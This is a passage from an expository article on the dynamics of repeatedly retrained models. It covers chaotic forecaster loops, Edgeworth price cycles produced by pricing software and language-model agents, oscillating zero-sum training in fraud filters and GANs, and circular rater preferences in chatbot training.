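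The average of the weights over many rounds can approach 0.7 even when the weights themselves never settle. In each round z falls by u(p − 0.7), so the average of p differs from 0.7 by the total change in z divided by the product of u and the number of rounds. Once the versions stay away from 0 and 1, z is bounded and this difference shrinks to zero. *Family of chaotic maps from game theory* (2018) proves the result for this family of rules in general. A developer could therefore find the stable model by averaging the weights of many unstable versions, which did not work in the clipped one-number loop. The unstable versions do not, however, perform better on average than the stable model. *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under such conditions, the long-run average of a convex loss is at least as high as the loss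 at the stable point.

### Why a cycle of three implies every other cycle

To prove chaos, Piliouras and Yu find a weight that moves one way in the first round but after three rounds is on the other side of its starting point. This guarantees a cycle of period three. Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke proved in 1975 that if a continuous rule for updating one number has a cycle of period three, it also has cycles of every other period.

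Call the three values low, middle and high, and suppose that low leads to middle, middle to high and high back to low. (The reverse order works the same way.) Let I be the interval from low to middle and J the interval from middle to high. Because the rule is continuous, it maps I onto an interval that contains J, and J onto one that contains both I and J. A version in I can therefore move to J, and a version in J can move to I or stay in J.

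The route I, J, J, J, J and back to I gives a cycle of period five. Some piece of I follows this route, and five rounds stretch that piece over the whole of I. A continuous curve that does this must meet the diagonal, as in the pencil drawing of forecasts and outcomes, so some value in the piece returns exactly to itself after five rounds. It cannot return earlier because it visits I only once in five rounds. A longer or shorter stay in J gives any other period.

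Li and Yorke's theorem also yields an uncountable set of starting values from which any two sequences repeatedly come arbitrarily close to each other and then separate. This set may be too small for a typical run to start in it. At L = 19, a weight of 0.947 is followed by 0.113, 0.9999 and 0.975, so Piliouras and Yu's condition holds and cycles of every period exist. Yet typical runs settle into the cycle of three in the table, because the other cycles are unstable. At L = 14 there is no cycle of three. After the first few rounds, the weight alternates between values above and below 0.7, so every cycle has an even period, although the values are irregular. The weight stays between about 0.30 and 0.68 in every second version and between 0.73 and 0.99 in the others.

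The proof also requires the two features to differ. If their variances are equal, the stable weight is one half. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) shows for an equivalent game that once this point becomes unstable, the versions approach an alternation between two values that add up to 1. When both variances are 5 and L = 14, these values are 0.97 and 0.03. The same paper uses a lemma that if a continuous rule on an interval has no cycle of period two, every starting value leads to a stable point.

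Real forecasters wouldn't all start from the same model or learn at the same rate. In the road version of the problem, *Chaos persists in large-scale multi-agent learning despite adaptive learning rates* (2023) extends the chaos result to drivers who adjust their own learning rates by comparing the two roads' average past performance. *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (2026) points to similar results for drivers with different fixed rates. Chaos can therefore occur without perfect synchrony, although these results concern drivers choosing roads, not firms retraining models.

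### When firms affect only some of their rivals

The influences add up to L because all the forecasters predict the same outcome. In other markets, a firm may affect some rivals but not others. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) represents this with a matrix whose entries show how far one firm's deployment can move another firm's best model. If all firms refit completely in every round, the loop must settle when the matrix's spectral radius is below 1. The spectral radius is the long-run factor by which a disturbance can grow or shrink on each pass through the network.

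If every firm can move every best model, including its own, by 0.1, the spectral radius is 0.1 times the number of firms, and convergence is no longer guaranteed once there are ten firms. If the firms form a ring in which each affects only the next, by 0.8, the spectral radius is 0.8 however many firms there are. An earlier condition multiplies 0.8 by the square root of the number of firms, so it could not guarantee convergence for even two firms in a ring. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) criticises that condition for becoming harder to meet as players join.

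A market with a spectral radius above 1 is not necessarily unstable. Mahrous and Di Pietro construct markets above this threshold in which the total losses of firms with only local information grow in proportion to time, whatever learning method they use, at least over a limited horizon. But in Piliouras and Yu's simulation, where the spectral radius equals L, forecasters who update gradually still converge at L = 8.

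### Retrained trading algorithms

*The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) simulates a market with more realistic learners. Investors use neural networks to forecast an asset's payoff from public records and combine the forecast with a private clue. Their orders set the price, which becomes part of the records they retrain on.

Shimao describes retraining as a map from one set of market statistics to the next. Near a stable point, eigenvalues replace the slope, and versions can start to alternate when an eigenvalue passes −1. But Shimao warns that this crossing doesn't by itself prove that a stable two-step cycle exists. For example, let x be the deviation from the stable point, and suppose that the next deviation is either −1.1x + x³ or −1.1x − x³. Both rules have a slope of −1.1 at zero. Under the first, small deviations grow into a stable alternation between about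 0.32 and −0.32, while under the second they grow without limit. An auditor who has estimated only the slope can tell that small deviations will grow, but not whether they will settle into a cycle.

Shimao ran nine markets for 12 retrainings each, with three random starts at each of three adoption levels of a larger network. Every retraining used fresh random data. A market counted as settled if both the precision of the information in its prices and the investors' responses to their private clues changed by less than 0.5% in each of the last three updates. None of the nine settled, and none showed a two-step cycle. When Shimao reused the same random shocks in every round, the three markets tested this way all settled. This suggests that sampling noise, rather than a cycle in the feedback, kept the models changing. Twelve rounds are too few to rule out a longer cycle or one that starts later.

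The market looked much steadier than the algorithms in it. Between the sixth and the twelfth retraining, the average precision of prices changed by about 0.4%. But when Shimao gave successive versions the same price histories, each of the last three updates changed the orders of investors with the small network by about 4.4% and those of investors with the large one by 5.0%. When the shocks were reused, the changes were below half a percent. Someone monitoring only prices would not see how much the trading rules were still changing.

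### Markets in which every move improves a shared quantity

Retraining can settle even when firms compete. *A Market for Accuracy* (Einav and Rosenfeld, 2025) studies firms competing for users, who each choose a provider that predicts correctly for them. If several do, the user picks one of them at random. Each firm retrains to maximize its market share, so it gives more weight to users whom its rivals get wrong.

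This market has a potential, a single quantity that changes by exactly as much as a firm's share when that firm changes its model. For a user whom three firms serve correctly, the potential includes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3. If a fourth firm becomes correct for that user, it wins the user a quarter of the time, and the potential also rises by 1/4. Every profitable change therefore raises the potential. The finite training set allows only finitely many combinations of predictions, so firms that retrain in turn must eventually stop. Two models trained against each other have no such quantity because one side's gain is the other's loss. Sellers who undercut each other's prices can keep making profitable moves forever.

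Einav and Rosenfeld tested markets of two to six firms on criminal-justice and census data, and the markets nearly settled within two rounds. The number of users for whom at least one firm was correct rose by 17% to 64%. A settled market can still contain inaccurate models. In one three-firm example, the first firm to move won 36% of the market with an accuracy below 50%, because it specialised in users whom the others got wrong. The guarantee also assumes that all firms train on the same data. Einav and Rosenfeld say it is unclear whether firms with different samples can reach an equilibrium.

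Competing firms need to take turns updating their models for retraining to settle. Suppose that two firms can choose between two classifiers, each correct for 70% of users, including 20% whom only that classifier gets right. If both firms use the first classifier, they split the 70% it gets right, so each has 35% of the market. If one firm switches, both have 45% and neither gains by switching again. But if both switch at the same time, each still has 35%, and both switch back in the next round.

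Piliouras and Yu's forecasters also share a quantity, the function Φ, and can still behave chaotically. A shared quantity helps only if the updates improve it, and updates that would each improve it alone can overshoot when all the forecasters make them at once. The 12 forecasters described at the start can avoid this by taking turns, each retraining on data that already reflect the previous forecaster's new model. Each update then overshoots only by that forecaster's own small influence. With s = 1 and all predictions starting at 0, the new predictions range from 0.28 to 0.51 in the second round and from 0.43 to 0.46 in the third, close to the stable value of 0.4545. However, each round takes 12 deployments instead of one.

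### Publishers who compete for citations

Taking turns does not guarantee settling if there is no shared quantity. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (Dekel, Madmon and colleagues, 2026) models a search system that writes an answer from published documents and cites its sources. Documents and answers are points in a space, and the answer lies at or near the average of the documents that the system uses. Publishers take turns editing their documents to gain citations, but incur a penalty for moving away from their original text. A publisher that moves its document also moves the answer.

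Under a winner-takes-all rule, the system cites only the document closest to its answer. Dekel and colleagues give an example with three publishers on a line. When one publisher moves its document to the midpoint between the other two, the average of all three falls exactly on that document, and the publisher gets every citation. Then the next publisher does the same, and so on without end. The documents move ever closer together, so a monitor that compared texts would show the market settling even as the citations kept passing from one publisher to the next.

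A linear rule gives every publisher a citation share that falls steadily with its document's distance from the answer. Dekel and colleagues prove that this market has a potential, and therefore settles, if the system uses all the documents to write its answer. The guarantee no longer holds if the system first selects only some of them, as most search systems do. In one example, three publishers on a line from 0 to 1 return to their starting positions after eight moves, each profitable for the publisher who made it. The question is at 0.5, and the system uses the two documents closest to it. The first publisher starts at 0 and the other two start at 0.2. The second moves to 0.8 in three steps, which draws the answer away from the first. The third then moves to 0.4, and the first jumps to 1. The second returns to 0.2, the third does the same, and the first goes back to 0.

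Such cycles are possible but not inevitable. Dekel and colleagues ran 500 simulations per setting, with five publishers and up to 1,000 moves each. Almost none of the winner-takes-all runs converged. With a softmax rule, which gives closer documents a larger share without excluding the rest, every run converged when the system used all the documents, although a sharp enough softmax can let publishers keep finding profitable moves forever. When the system relied partly on its own knowledge, the winner-takes-all rule produced more relevant answers and citations than either of the two stable rules, even though the publishers kept rewriting their documents.

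## Pricing programs that undercut and then reset

At many petrol stations and in some online shops, prices fall in small steps, jump back up and start falling again. These are the best-documented cycles in markets where programs set prices. Economists call them Edgeworth cycles after Francis Edgeworth, who described oscillating prices in 1897. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed in 1988 how these cycles can arise between two far-sighted sellers of the same product who take turns setting a price. Some pricing programs learn from their own sales and so form retraining loops. Others apply a fixed rule, and their prices can cycle without any retraining.

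For example, suppose two sellers pay 3 for each unit and buyers want 12 − p units when the lowest price is p. If both sellers charge the same price, they split the sales equally. The sellers take turns setting prices, and each cuts to 1 below its rival's price if that immediately earns more than matching it. When the rival charges 8, matching earns 5 on each of two units, or 10, while charging 7 earns 4 on each of five units, or 20. Cutting also earns more than matching at the other rival prices from 10 down to 5. When the rival charges 4, another cut would bring the price down to cost, so the seller returns to 10. The newly set prices therefore fall from 10 to 4 in steps of 1 and then repeat, a cycle of seven turns with an average price of 7.

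A seller that jumps back to 10 sells nothing for two turns, while its rival sells eight units at 4 and then three at 9, so each seller would rather the other jumped first. In Maskin and Tirole's model, both therefore choose at random between waiting and jumping when the price reaches the bottom. The model also has equilibria with a steady high price, which neither seller undercuts because a cut would start a price war.

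### Sellers that learn to cycle

In *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, Klein (2021) simulated two pricing programs that took turns setting prices and learned through Q-learning, a trial-and-error method. Each program kept a table of estimated long-run profits for every possible reply to every price its rival might charge. After a reply, it used the resulting profits to calculate a new estimate and moved that reply's entry 30% of the way towards it. The program chose either a random price or the one with the highest estimate, and the chance of a random choice fell from 100% at the start to one in a million at the end.

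Klein ran the simulation 1,000 times, for 500,000 periods each. With seven possible prices, 667 runs ended at a steady price above the competitive level, and neither seller could have done better by changing its pricing rule. In 241 of these runs, the price was the one that maximises joint profit. With 25 possible prices, almost no run reached such an equilibrium, and the sellers typically ended in an undercutting cycle. Q-learners cannot randomise when the price reaches the bottom of the cycle, as Maskin and Tirole's sellers do, so the same seller raised the price back up every time and the other profited from it.

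By the end of these runs, the programs had practically stopped experimenting and followed fixed rules. Prices still cycled under those rules because each program was reacting to its rival's last price, so freezing both programs would not have stopped the swings. More experimentation might have, since in nearly every run with 25 prices at least one seller could have earned more with a different rule.

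*Artificial Collusion* objects that Q-learning finds collusive equilibria too slowly to matter to a firm. 500,000 periods would take 57 years at one price change an hour, and almost a year at one a minute. Klein presents the simulation as a proof of concept and notes that firms could first train such programs in a simulated market. Klein adds that this kind of collusion would disappear if sellers had to change prices at the same moment and could not react to past prices. Taking turns therefore sustains high prices here, whereas it helped the forecasters who shared a market settle and avoid chaos.

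### Fixed rules on Amazon

Many Amazon sellers use a repricing program to set their prices. Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* distinguishes two rules these programs follow. An undercutting rule prices just below the cheapest competitor until it reaches a minimum set by the seller. A resetting rule does the same, but raises the price back to a set maximum once it reaches the minimum. Undercutting is attractive because Amazon features one offer behind the main purchase button on each product page, and a rival's price cut of 1% can more than halve a seller's demand.

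Sellers that began using a repricing program cut their prices by 16.93%, and market prices fell by 9.67%. On the day of the switch, the adopting sellers' prices were already about 7% lower, but Musolff estimates no change in the price of the featured offer. That price was down by about 1% after five days and 9% after 60, so a test in the first week would have missed most of the effect. Adopting a resetting rule, by contrast, eventually raised competitors' prices and the market price by 11.4% where a product had fewer than six serious competitors.

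In Musolff's two-seller model, prices cycle only if one seller uses the undercutting rule and the other uses the resetting rule. Two undercutters drive the price down to cost, where it stays. Two resetters also end up at cost, because either could capture the whole market by holding its price just below the other's minimum. With three sellers, prices can still cycle if one is an undercutter and two are resetters, but two undercutters would keep reacting to each other's low prices and ignore the reset.

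The resetting seller chooses the prices at which the cycle starts and ends. It gains from letting the price fall another step as long as profit at that step exceeds the average over the whole cycle, including the time lost to resetting. The same comparison determines the starting price, so profit is equal at the top and bottom of the cycle. If profit also declines symmetrically on both sides of the monopoly price, the average price during the fall equals the monopoly price. For example, if cost is zero, demand is 20 − p and a reset takes as much selling time as a price fall of 1, the monopoly price is 10 and the best cycle runs from about 14 down to about 6.

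Cycling was relatively rare in the data, even among products with at least one seller using a repricing program. Musolff's detection method counted a pattern as cycling only if it had at least seven steps per cycle and at least four cycles in a row. When the method detected a cycling offer, it detected a second one for the same product only 35% of the time, although theory requires two, so it either missed some cycles or counted noise as cycles.

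None of this requires the programs to learn. If anyone learned, it was the sellers and the repricing companies, which developed resetting to escape price wars. An auditor who finds that a program never updates itself therefore cannot conclude that its prices are stable.

### Fuel prices, with and without learning software

Fuel prices cycled long before today's pricing software. Noel (2007), in *Edgeworth Price Cycles*, recorded station prices in Toronto every twelve hours and found large, rapid cycles that were closely synchronised across stations. De Haas (2019) notes that prices in some markets rise and fall by 5–10% within hours. Doyle, Muehlegger and Samphantharak (2010), in *Edgeworth Cycles Revisited*, compared daily station prices in 115 American cities and found that cycles were much less likely in the most and least concentrated markets.

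Pricing software that learns became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Clark and Ershov (2023) report in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that its vendors describe programs that set prices, observe sales and use the results in the next decision, mostly without human intervention. This is a retraining loop. Researchers could not see the software or who used it, so Clark, Ershov and two co-authors looked for abrupt changes in four aspects of a station's pricing, such as the number of daily price changes and the speed of its reactions to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these aspects changed abruptly within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

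Stations may adopt pricing software because their circumstances are changing anyway, so the researchers used adoption by the rest of a station's brand to isolate the software's effect. Margins rose by roughly 15%. In the published version of the study, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) find no increase for stations without local competitors. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and Clark and Ershov put that increase at almost 40%. Adopters in such markets became quicker to match a rival's price cut but no more likely to follow a price rise.

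This is good evidence that the software weakened competition, but it is about margins, not cycles. The evidence that learning programs can settle into an undercutting cycle still comes from simulations, and the cycles on Amazon and in Toronto do not depend on programs that learn.

### Language-model agents

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested both standard learning algorithms and agents built on language models in a market where the cheapest seller wins every sale. They paired seven standard algorithms, not including Q-learning, in all 28 combinations, including each with itself, and ran every market ten times for ten million periods. In 25 of the 28 markets, the price ended near the competitive level. The clearest exception was a market with two copies of UCB, an algorithm that rates rarely tried prices optimistically,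 where prices stayed near the maximum. When neither algorithm used its rival's prices, prices took a median of 600,000 periods to settle.

The language-model agents adapted through their prompts, which contained market histories and the agents' own notes. The models themselves stayed fixed, so these were not retraining loops in the strict sense. Agents that received the full price history and set one price per period kept prices high when they played each other. Agents that received only summaries of their own results, and chose a set of price probabilities for the next 25 or 50 periods, ended near the competitive price.

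Cycles appeared in some of the other markets. In one, an agent repeatedly restored a high price while its rival, which could not see that price, sold just below it. The first agent sometimes cut its own price to win back sales, then raised it again. The price averaged 0.26 over the last 100 periods, against a ceiling of 0.36 and a competitive price of at most about 0.13. When the rival could see the first agent's price, the market stayed close to the ceiling. With three agents of the high-price type, the price kept falling towards the competitive level and jumping back, while four such agents all held the ceiling from period 74 onwards. Each result comes from a single run of 300 periods, so these runs show that such agents can cycle, but not how often. They also don't show whether the number of agents caused the difference between the last two markets.

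### Cycles and steady high prices

In the worked example, the average price is 7, but buyers who choose the cheaper seller pay less on average. They never pay 10, because when one seller jumps to that price, the other still charges 4. The lowest price on offer runs 4, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 and averages 6.14. These buyers also purchase more when prices are low, so they pay an average of 5.59 per unit. The difference between what the units are worth to them and what they pay is the same as it would be at a steady price of about 5.9. They are better off than they would be at a steady 7, but much worse off than if competition held the price at 4. Someone who always buys from the same seller, whatever the price, still pays 7 on average.

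Several studies of fuel prices suggest that buyers pay less when prices cycle. Noel (2015), in *Do Edgeworth price cycles lead to higher or lower prices?*, used a refinery fire that stopped decades-old cycles within days, and found that cycling lowers prices and margins. *Edgeworth price cycles in gasoline* (2012) followed 350 American metropolitan areas from 1996 to 2010. Prices were lower in the areas that began to cycle, most of which were in the upper Midwest.

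However, the answer can depend on what researchers count as a cycle. *Detecting Edgeworth Cycles* (Holt, Igami and Scheidegger, 2021) tested ten detection methods on station prices from Germany and two Australian states. Most were accurate in Australia, but only a few could detect the subtler German cycles. Whether cycles went with higher or lower markups depended on the method. The effect on buyers also depends on what prices would be without cycling. In Noel's case they would have been steadier but higher, whereas resetting on Amazon replaced a price war that had been good for buyers.

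### What a sample of prices misses

Suppose the sellers in the example make one move a day, so the cycle lasts a week. A regulator who checks the price on a single day may find 4 and conclude that competition is fierce, or find 10 and suspect a cartel. Comparing two consecutive days doesn't help much, because the price falls on six days out of seven. A regulator who checks every Monday would always find the same price. A 28-day average would be 7 whatever the starting day, but it would also be 7 for a steady price of 7 or a cycle between 8 and 6.

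A record of every price change would distinguish these cases, and sales volumes would show what buyers paid. Bichler and colleagues likewise argue that regulators need transaction-level price paths, because very different behaviour can produce the same average.

A regulator can also fix the time of the jump. Since April 2026, German petrol stations have been allowed to raise prices only once a day, at noon. Radio Hamburg's *Hamburger Kartellbehörde prüft Verstöße gegen 12-Uhr-Regel* reports that the Federal Cartel Office has recorded many deviations. If stations comply, the lowest price of the day comes just before noon, and an inspector who always checked just after noon would see only the peaks. Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel* describes the government's first evaluation, which found that prices were steadier over the day but probably not lower. ntv's *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder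 abgeschafft?* (2026) reports that by September drivers knew when to fill up, but the hoped-for price cuts had not arrived, and the upper house of parliament was to consider abolishing the rule.

Testing the programs directly can show why a price is high. In the 241 runs that had reached the joint-profit maximum, Klein forced one seller to cut its price. A price war followed, that seller lost more than it gained, and the price returned to its old level within a few periods. A regulator could run the same test on a program before its release, as Clark and Ershov suggest. But the result may hold only for the rivals and information used in the test, since Bichler and colleagues obtained high, competitive and cycling prices from agents built on the same language model.

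## Two models trained against each other

A bank and the people who defraud it have directly opposed interests, unlike two sellers, who can both gain from a high price. Game theorists call such a contest zero-sum because one side's gain is the other's loss. If the bank's fraud filter learns to catch one kind of attack, the fraudsters switch to another, and the bank retrains the filter on the new attacks. When both sides keep learning, their strategies can cycle without settling. Most of what researchers know about this comes from the laboratory, where developers train two models against each other, or one model against copies of itself.

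Suppose that fraudsters can use either stolen cards or fake bank transfers, and that the bank can afford a fixed number of checks a day. A share ½ + x of the fraud uses cards, and the filter directs a share ½ + y of the checks to card payments. If the chance of catching a fraud equals the share of checks on its route, the bank catches

(½ + x)(½ + y) + (½ − x)(½ − y) = ½ + 2xy

of all fraud. Apart from the constants, the filter tries to maximise xy and the fraudsters try to minimise it. At x = y = 0, neither side can gain by changing its own number, so this point is an equilibrium. A filter that splits its checks evenly catches half of the fraud whatever the fraudsters do.

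### Circling the equilibrium

In gradient play, neither side is given the equilibrium in advance. Each keeps moving its own number in the direction that currently helps it. With the speeds suitably scaled, y rises at rate x and x falls at rate y. The squared distance from the equilibrium, x² + y², therefore changes at rate 2x(−y) + 2y(x) = 0, so the two sides circle the equilibrium without getting closer.

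Suppose most fraud uses cards and the checks are evenly split. The filter moves checks to cards, and the fraudsters start to leave. When the fraud is evenly split, the filter is checking cards most heavily, so the fraudsters keep moving to transfers. The filter stays a quarter of a cycle behind the fraudsters. Bailey and Piliouras (2019), in *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System*, show that the same equations describe a mass on a spring. One player's strategy corresponds to the mass's position, the other's to its momentum, and the constant distance from the equilibrium to its energy.

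If the circle has a radius of 0.4, the share of fraud caught swings between 34% and 66% twice in every cycle. A test of the filter on a single day could give any result in that range, even though the long-run average stays at 50%, the same as at the equilibrium.

### Simultaneous steps and turns

Real models learn in separate steps. If both sides take a step of size η at the same time, each responds to the other's old position:

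x(t+1) = x(t) − η y(t), y(t+1) = y(t) + η x(t).

Squaring and adding shows that each step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + η²). The distance grows because each step follows the tangent of the circle and so ends slightly outside it. With η = 0.1 the factor is about 1.005, so after 100 steps the distance is 1.64 times its starting value. Smaller steps slow the outward spiral but cannot reverse it, because the factor is always above 1. If x and y are bounded, the spiral grows until it reaches the bounds, and the two sides then keep circling at roughly that size.

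The distance from equilibrium stops growing if the two sides take turns. Suppose the fraudsters move first and the filter then responds to their new position, so that y(t+1) = y(t) + η x(t+1). Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, show that a slightly altered squared distance, which in this game is x² + y² − ηxy, then stays exactly constant. For η below 2, this keeps the two sides on an ellipse around the equilibrium. With η = 0.1 and a start at (1, 0), the ordinary distance always stays between 0.98 and 1.03.

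With η = 1, play starting at (1, 0) goes through (1, 1), (0, 1), (−1, 0), (−1, −1) and (0, −1) before returning to (1, 0), a cycle of period six. With η = 0.1, play never repeats exactly but keeps returning arbitrarily close to earlier points. Taking turns let the 12 forecasters who shared a market settle, but here it only keeps the cycle from growing.

### Why play keeps returning

*Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves that this behaviour is common to a large family of learning rules. Each player keeps a running total of how well each of its strategies would have done. It then plays the mix of strategies that maximises the combined total minus a penalty that discourages putting everything on one strategy. Gradient play and multiplicative updates like those of the market forecasters belong to this family, and the two players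 may use different penalties. In a two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium in which both players use all their strategies, play from almost every starting point returns arbitrarily close to where it started infinitely often.

The proof relies on two facts. First, play preserves volume when each starting point is described by the differences between the running totals. A small cloud of starting points can shear and stretch, but its volume stays the same because the rate at which a player's totals change depends only on the opponent's mix. The cloud therefore can't shrink to a point, as it would if play settled. Second, play stays within bounds because, as in the fraud game, a measure of distance from the equilibrium never changes.

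A theorem that Henri Poincaré proved in 1890 then explains why play returns close to where it started. Suppose play stays within a region of area 1 and starts from somewhere in a patch of area 0.001. The patch keeps its area as it moves, so if it and its next 1,000 positions did not overlap, they would need a total area of 1.001, more than the region has. At least two of these positions must overlap, and running play backwards from the overlap shows that some points of the original patch return to it within 1,000 rounds.

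When there are many strategies, the argument's bound on the return time is too large to be useful. A patch that covers a tenth of the range in each of 20 dimensions fills only 10⁻²⁰ of the volume, so the guaranteed return could take up to 10²⁰ rounds. A developer therefore can't conclude from the theorem that last year's model will return next year.

The theorem also assumes continuous time. Simultaneous discrete steps don't preserve volume, and in the fraud game each one enlarges areas by a factor of 1 + η². Bailey and colleagues show that recurrence returns when the players alternate gradient steps that are not too large, because each player's turn only shears the cloud, which leaves its area unchanged. The theorem further requires an equilibrium that uses every strategy. Without one, the strategies that no equilibrium uses die out. For example, if fraudsters had a third route that was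 too expensive to be worthwhile at any equilibrium, its share would fade while the other two kept cycling. If the only equilibrium is for each side to use a single strategy, play converges to it.

### The average settles when play does not

In the fraud game, play keeps circling the equilibrium, but the average position converges to it, for the same reason that the forecasters' average weight does in the chaotic market. After T rounds, the average of y is (x(0) − x(T))/(ηT), which shrinks towards zero if x stays bounded. When the models take turns updating, with η = 0.1 and a start at (1, 0), the average of y is within about 0.02 of the equilibrium after 1,000 rounds, while y itself still swings between about −1 and 1.

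The bound on x is essential. With simultaneous steps and no bounds, the average after 1,000 rounds is about 1.4 from the equilibrium, farther than the starting point.

A bank could use the average by splitting its checks according to the mean of all past values of y. Neural networks are harder to average, because averaging the parameters of two networks does not generally average their behaviour. The developer would instead have to keep every version and choose one at random for each case. Zhou, Fazel and Du call this prohibitive for large language models in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025), so a guarantee about the average is of little use to a developer who will release only the latest version.

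A good performance record doesn't show that the latest version has settled. Mertikopoulos and colleagues note that play can have equally low regret whether it settles, is recurrent or is even chaotic. Regret measures how much better a player would have done with its best fixed choice.

### Generative adversarial networks

This kind of cycling became a practical problem with generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. In a GAN, a generator learns to produce images that fool a discriminator, while the discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. By 2018 GANs were one of the main ways to generate images, but their training often failed to converge.

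*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) reduces the problem to one parameter on each side. Every real data point is 0. The generator always produces the same number θ, and the discriminator gives any number z the score ψz. The generator minimises f(ψθ) and the discriminator maximises it, where f is an increasing function that depends on the type of GAN. If f(t) = t, this is the game with xy.

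When θ is above 0, the discriminator learns to give larger numbers a higher score for being fake, which pushes the generator down towards 0. But the discriminator's slope is steepest when the generator reaches 0, so it pushes the generator past it. The generator turns back only after the slope changes sign. Even a generator that starts at 0 doesn't stay there if the discriminator's slope isn't zero, because nothing removes that slope.

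Mescheder and colleagues prove that θ² + ψ² stays constant in continuous time and that simultaneous updates always lead away from the equilibrium. They observed stable cycles with alternating updates. Giving the discriminator several updates for each generator update does not help. It only speeds up the rotation and, beyond a limit, makes training diverge. Wasserstein GANs, a popular variant, converge if the discriminator trains to its optimum before every generator update, but may not converge with the fixed number of discriminator updates that developers use in practice.

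The example matters for images because real images occupy only a thin part of the space of possible pixel patterns. The discriminator can keep a slope pointing away from this thin part even when the generator's images are perfect. If the data and the generated samples instead spread over the whole space, training with small enough steps converges near the equilibrium, under some further assumptions. Mescheder and colleagues therefore offer the cycle as an explanation for the instability of real GANs, but a one-parameter model cannot show how much of that instability the cycle causes.

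They found two remedies that work in the example. Developers can add noise to both real and generated samples, which spreads them over the space, or they can penalise the discriminator for any slope at the real data. The penalty acts like friction on the spring, so the swings die out. They also used a simplified version of the penalty to train generators of high-resolution images. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025) applies the one-parameter test to a newer loss. There, the newer loss differs from the older one only by a constant, so without such a penalty, training still "runs in circles and never converges".

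### When a group's preferences are circular

Chatbot developers commonly show raters two answers to the same question and train the model towards the kind they prefer. The standard method assumes that every answer has a score r and raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))). With fixed scores, if most raters prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, then most must also prefer A to C.

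A group can violate this even if each member is consistent. Suppose A is a brief answer, B a thorough one and C a friendly one. A third of the raters rank them A, B, C; another third B, C, A; and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, which has the same structure as rock-paper-scissors.

Some researchers therefore treat training as a zero-sum game between two copies of the model, in which a copy's payoff is the probability that raters prefer its answer. At equilibrium, the model wins at least half of its comparisons against any other model. With the three groups of raters, the equilibrium model gives each answer a third of the time.

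In self-play, the model generates several answers and learns to favor those that beat its typical output. For example, a model might answer A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. Against this mix, A wins 52% of comparisons, B 45% and C 53%. C gains share fastest because it beats A, the most common answer. Once C is common, B gains, and once B is common, A gains. With multiplicative updates at a fixed learning rate, the swings grow with each cycle, like the spiral from simultaneous steps. Late versions of the model would give almost only one kind of answer, then almost only another.

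In the extreme case, successive versions would answer only A, then only C, then only B and then only A again. Each version would win 67% of comparisons with its predecessor, so a developer who compared only neighbouring versions would see an improvement every time. Against a fixed competitor that always answers A, the scores would be 50%, 67%, 33% and 50%. A rise from 50% to 67% could therefore be part of the cycle rather than a lasting gain.

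Circular preferences among A, B and C do not always cause cycling. Suppose most raters prefer a fourth answer, D, to each of the three. The only equilibrium is then to answer D every time, and play converges to it by the result on equilibria with a single strategy.

It is unclear how often real preferences produce the harmful kind of circle. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, a model trained with a method called MPO won fewer comparisons against the starting model than one trained with Nash-MD did, but it beat the Nash-MD model directly. Zhou and colleagues see this as non-transitive behaviour, though fixed scores for individual answers could also produce it, since a model's win rate averages over many questions and answers. The results contain no circle, because both models beat the starting model, and all six methods tested fall into a single order in which each beats all those below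 it.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, model the two kinds of preference separately. Their model combines a difference between two scores, which can only rank answers, with a term that can represent circles. To test whether it could learn circles, they built some from a public data set with ratings of four answers per question on several criteria. They arranged three answers in a circle and, in some cases, let the fourth beat them all. When there was a dominant answer, the model learned to recognise it first and then learned the circle. On RewardBench 2, a standard test of preference models that does not use these constructed circles, the model's average accuracy was 57.6% with the smaller of two base models and 71.0% with the larger, compared with 55.9% and 70.1% for a model with scores alone. These experiments show that a model can represent circular preferences,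 but not that raters commonly have them.

### Steps that turn inwards

Several methods correct the direction of a step so that it points into the circle instead of along the tangent. In an extragradient step, both sides make a trial move, compute their gradients there, and then use those gradients to step from their original positions. An optimistic step extrapolates the opponent's latest change, so it uses twice the latest gradient minus the previous one, for example x(t+1) = x(t) − η(2y(t) − y(t−1)). Regularised methods add a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference point.

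The table compares these methods in the game with payoff xy. The step size is 0.1, and play starts at a distance of 1 from the equilibrium.

| Update | Distance after 100 steps |
| --- | --- |
| Simultaneous | 1.64 |
| Taking turns | between 0.98 and 1.03 |
| Extragradient | 0.61 |
| Optimistic | 0.61 |
| Simultaneous, with a penalty of strength 0.1 | 0.61 |

The last row assumes that the penalty pulls both sides towards the equilibrium, but a developer would not usually know where the equilibrium is. If the penalty pulls them towards the point (1, 0) instead, play settles at about (0.01, 0.10). This is the same kind of lasting bias that Hardt's penalty caused in the one-number loop. Extragradient and optimistic steps have no such bias, although an extragradient step needs two measurements of the gradient.

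### Self-play experiments with language models

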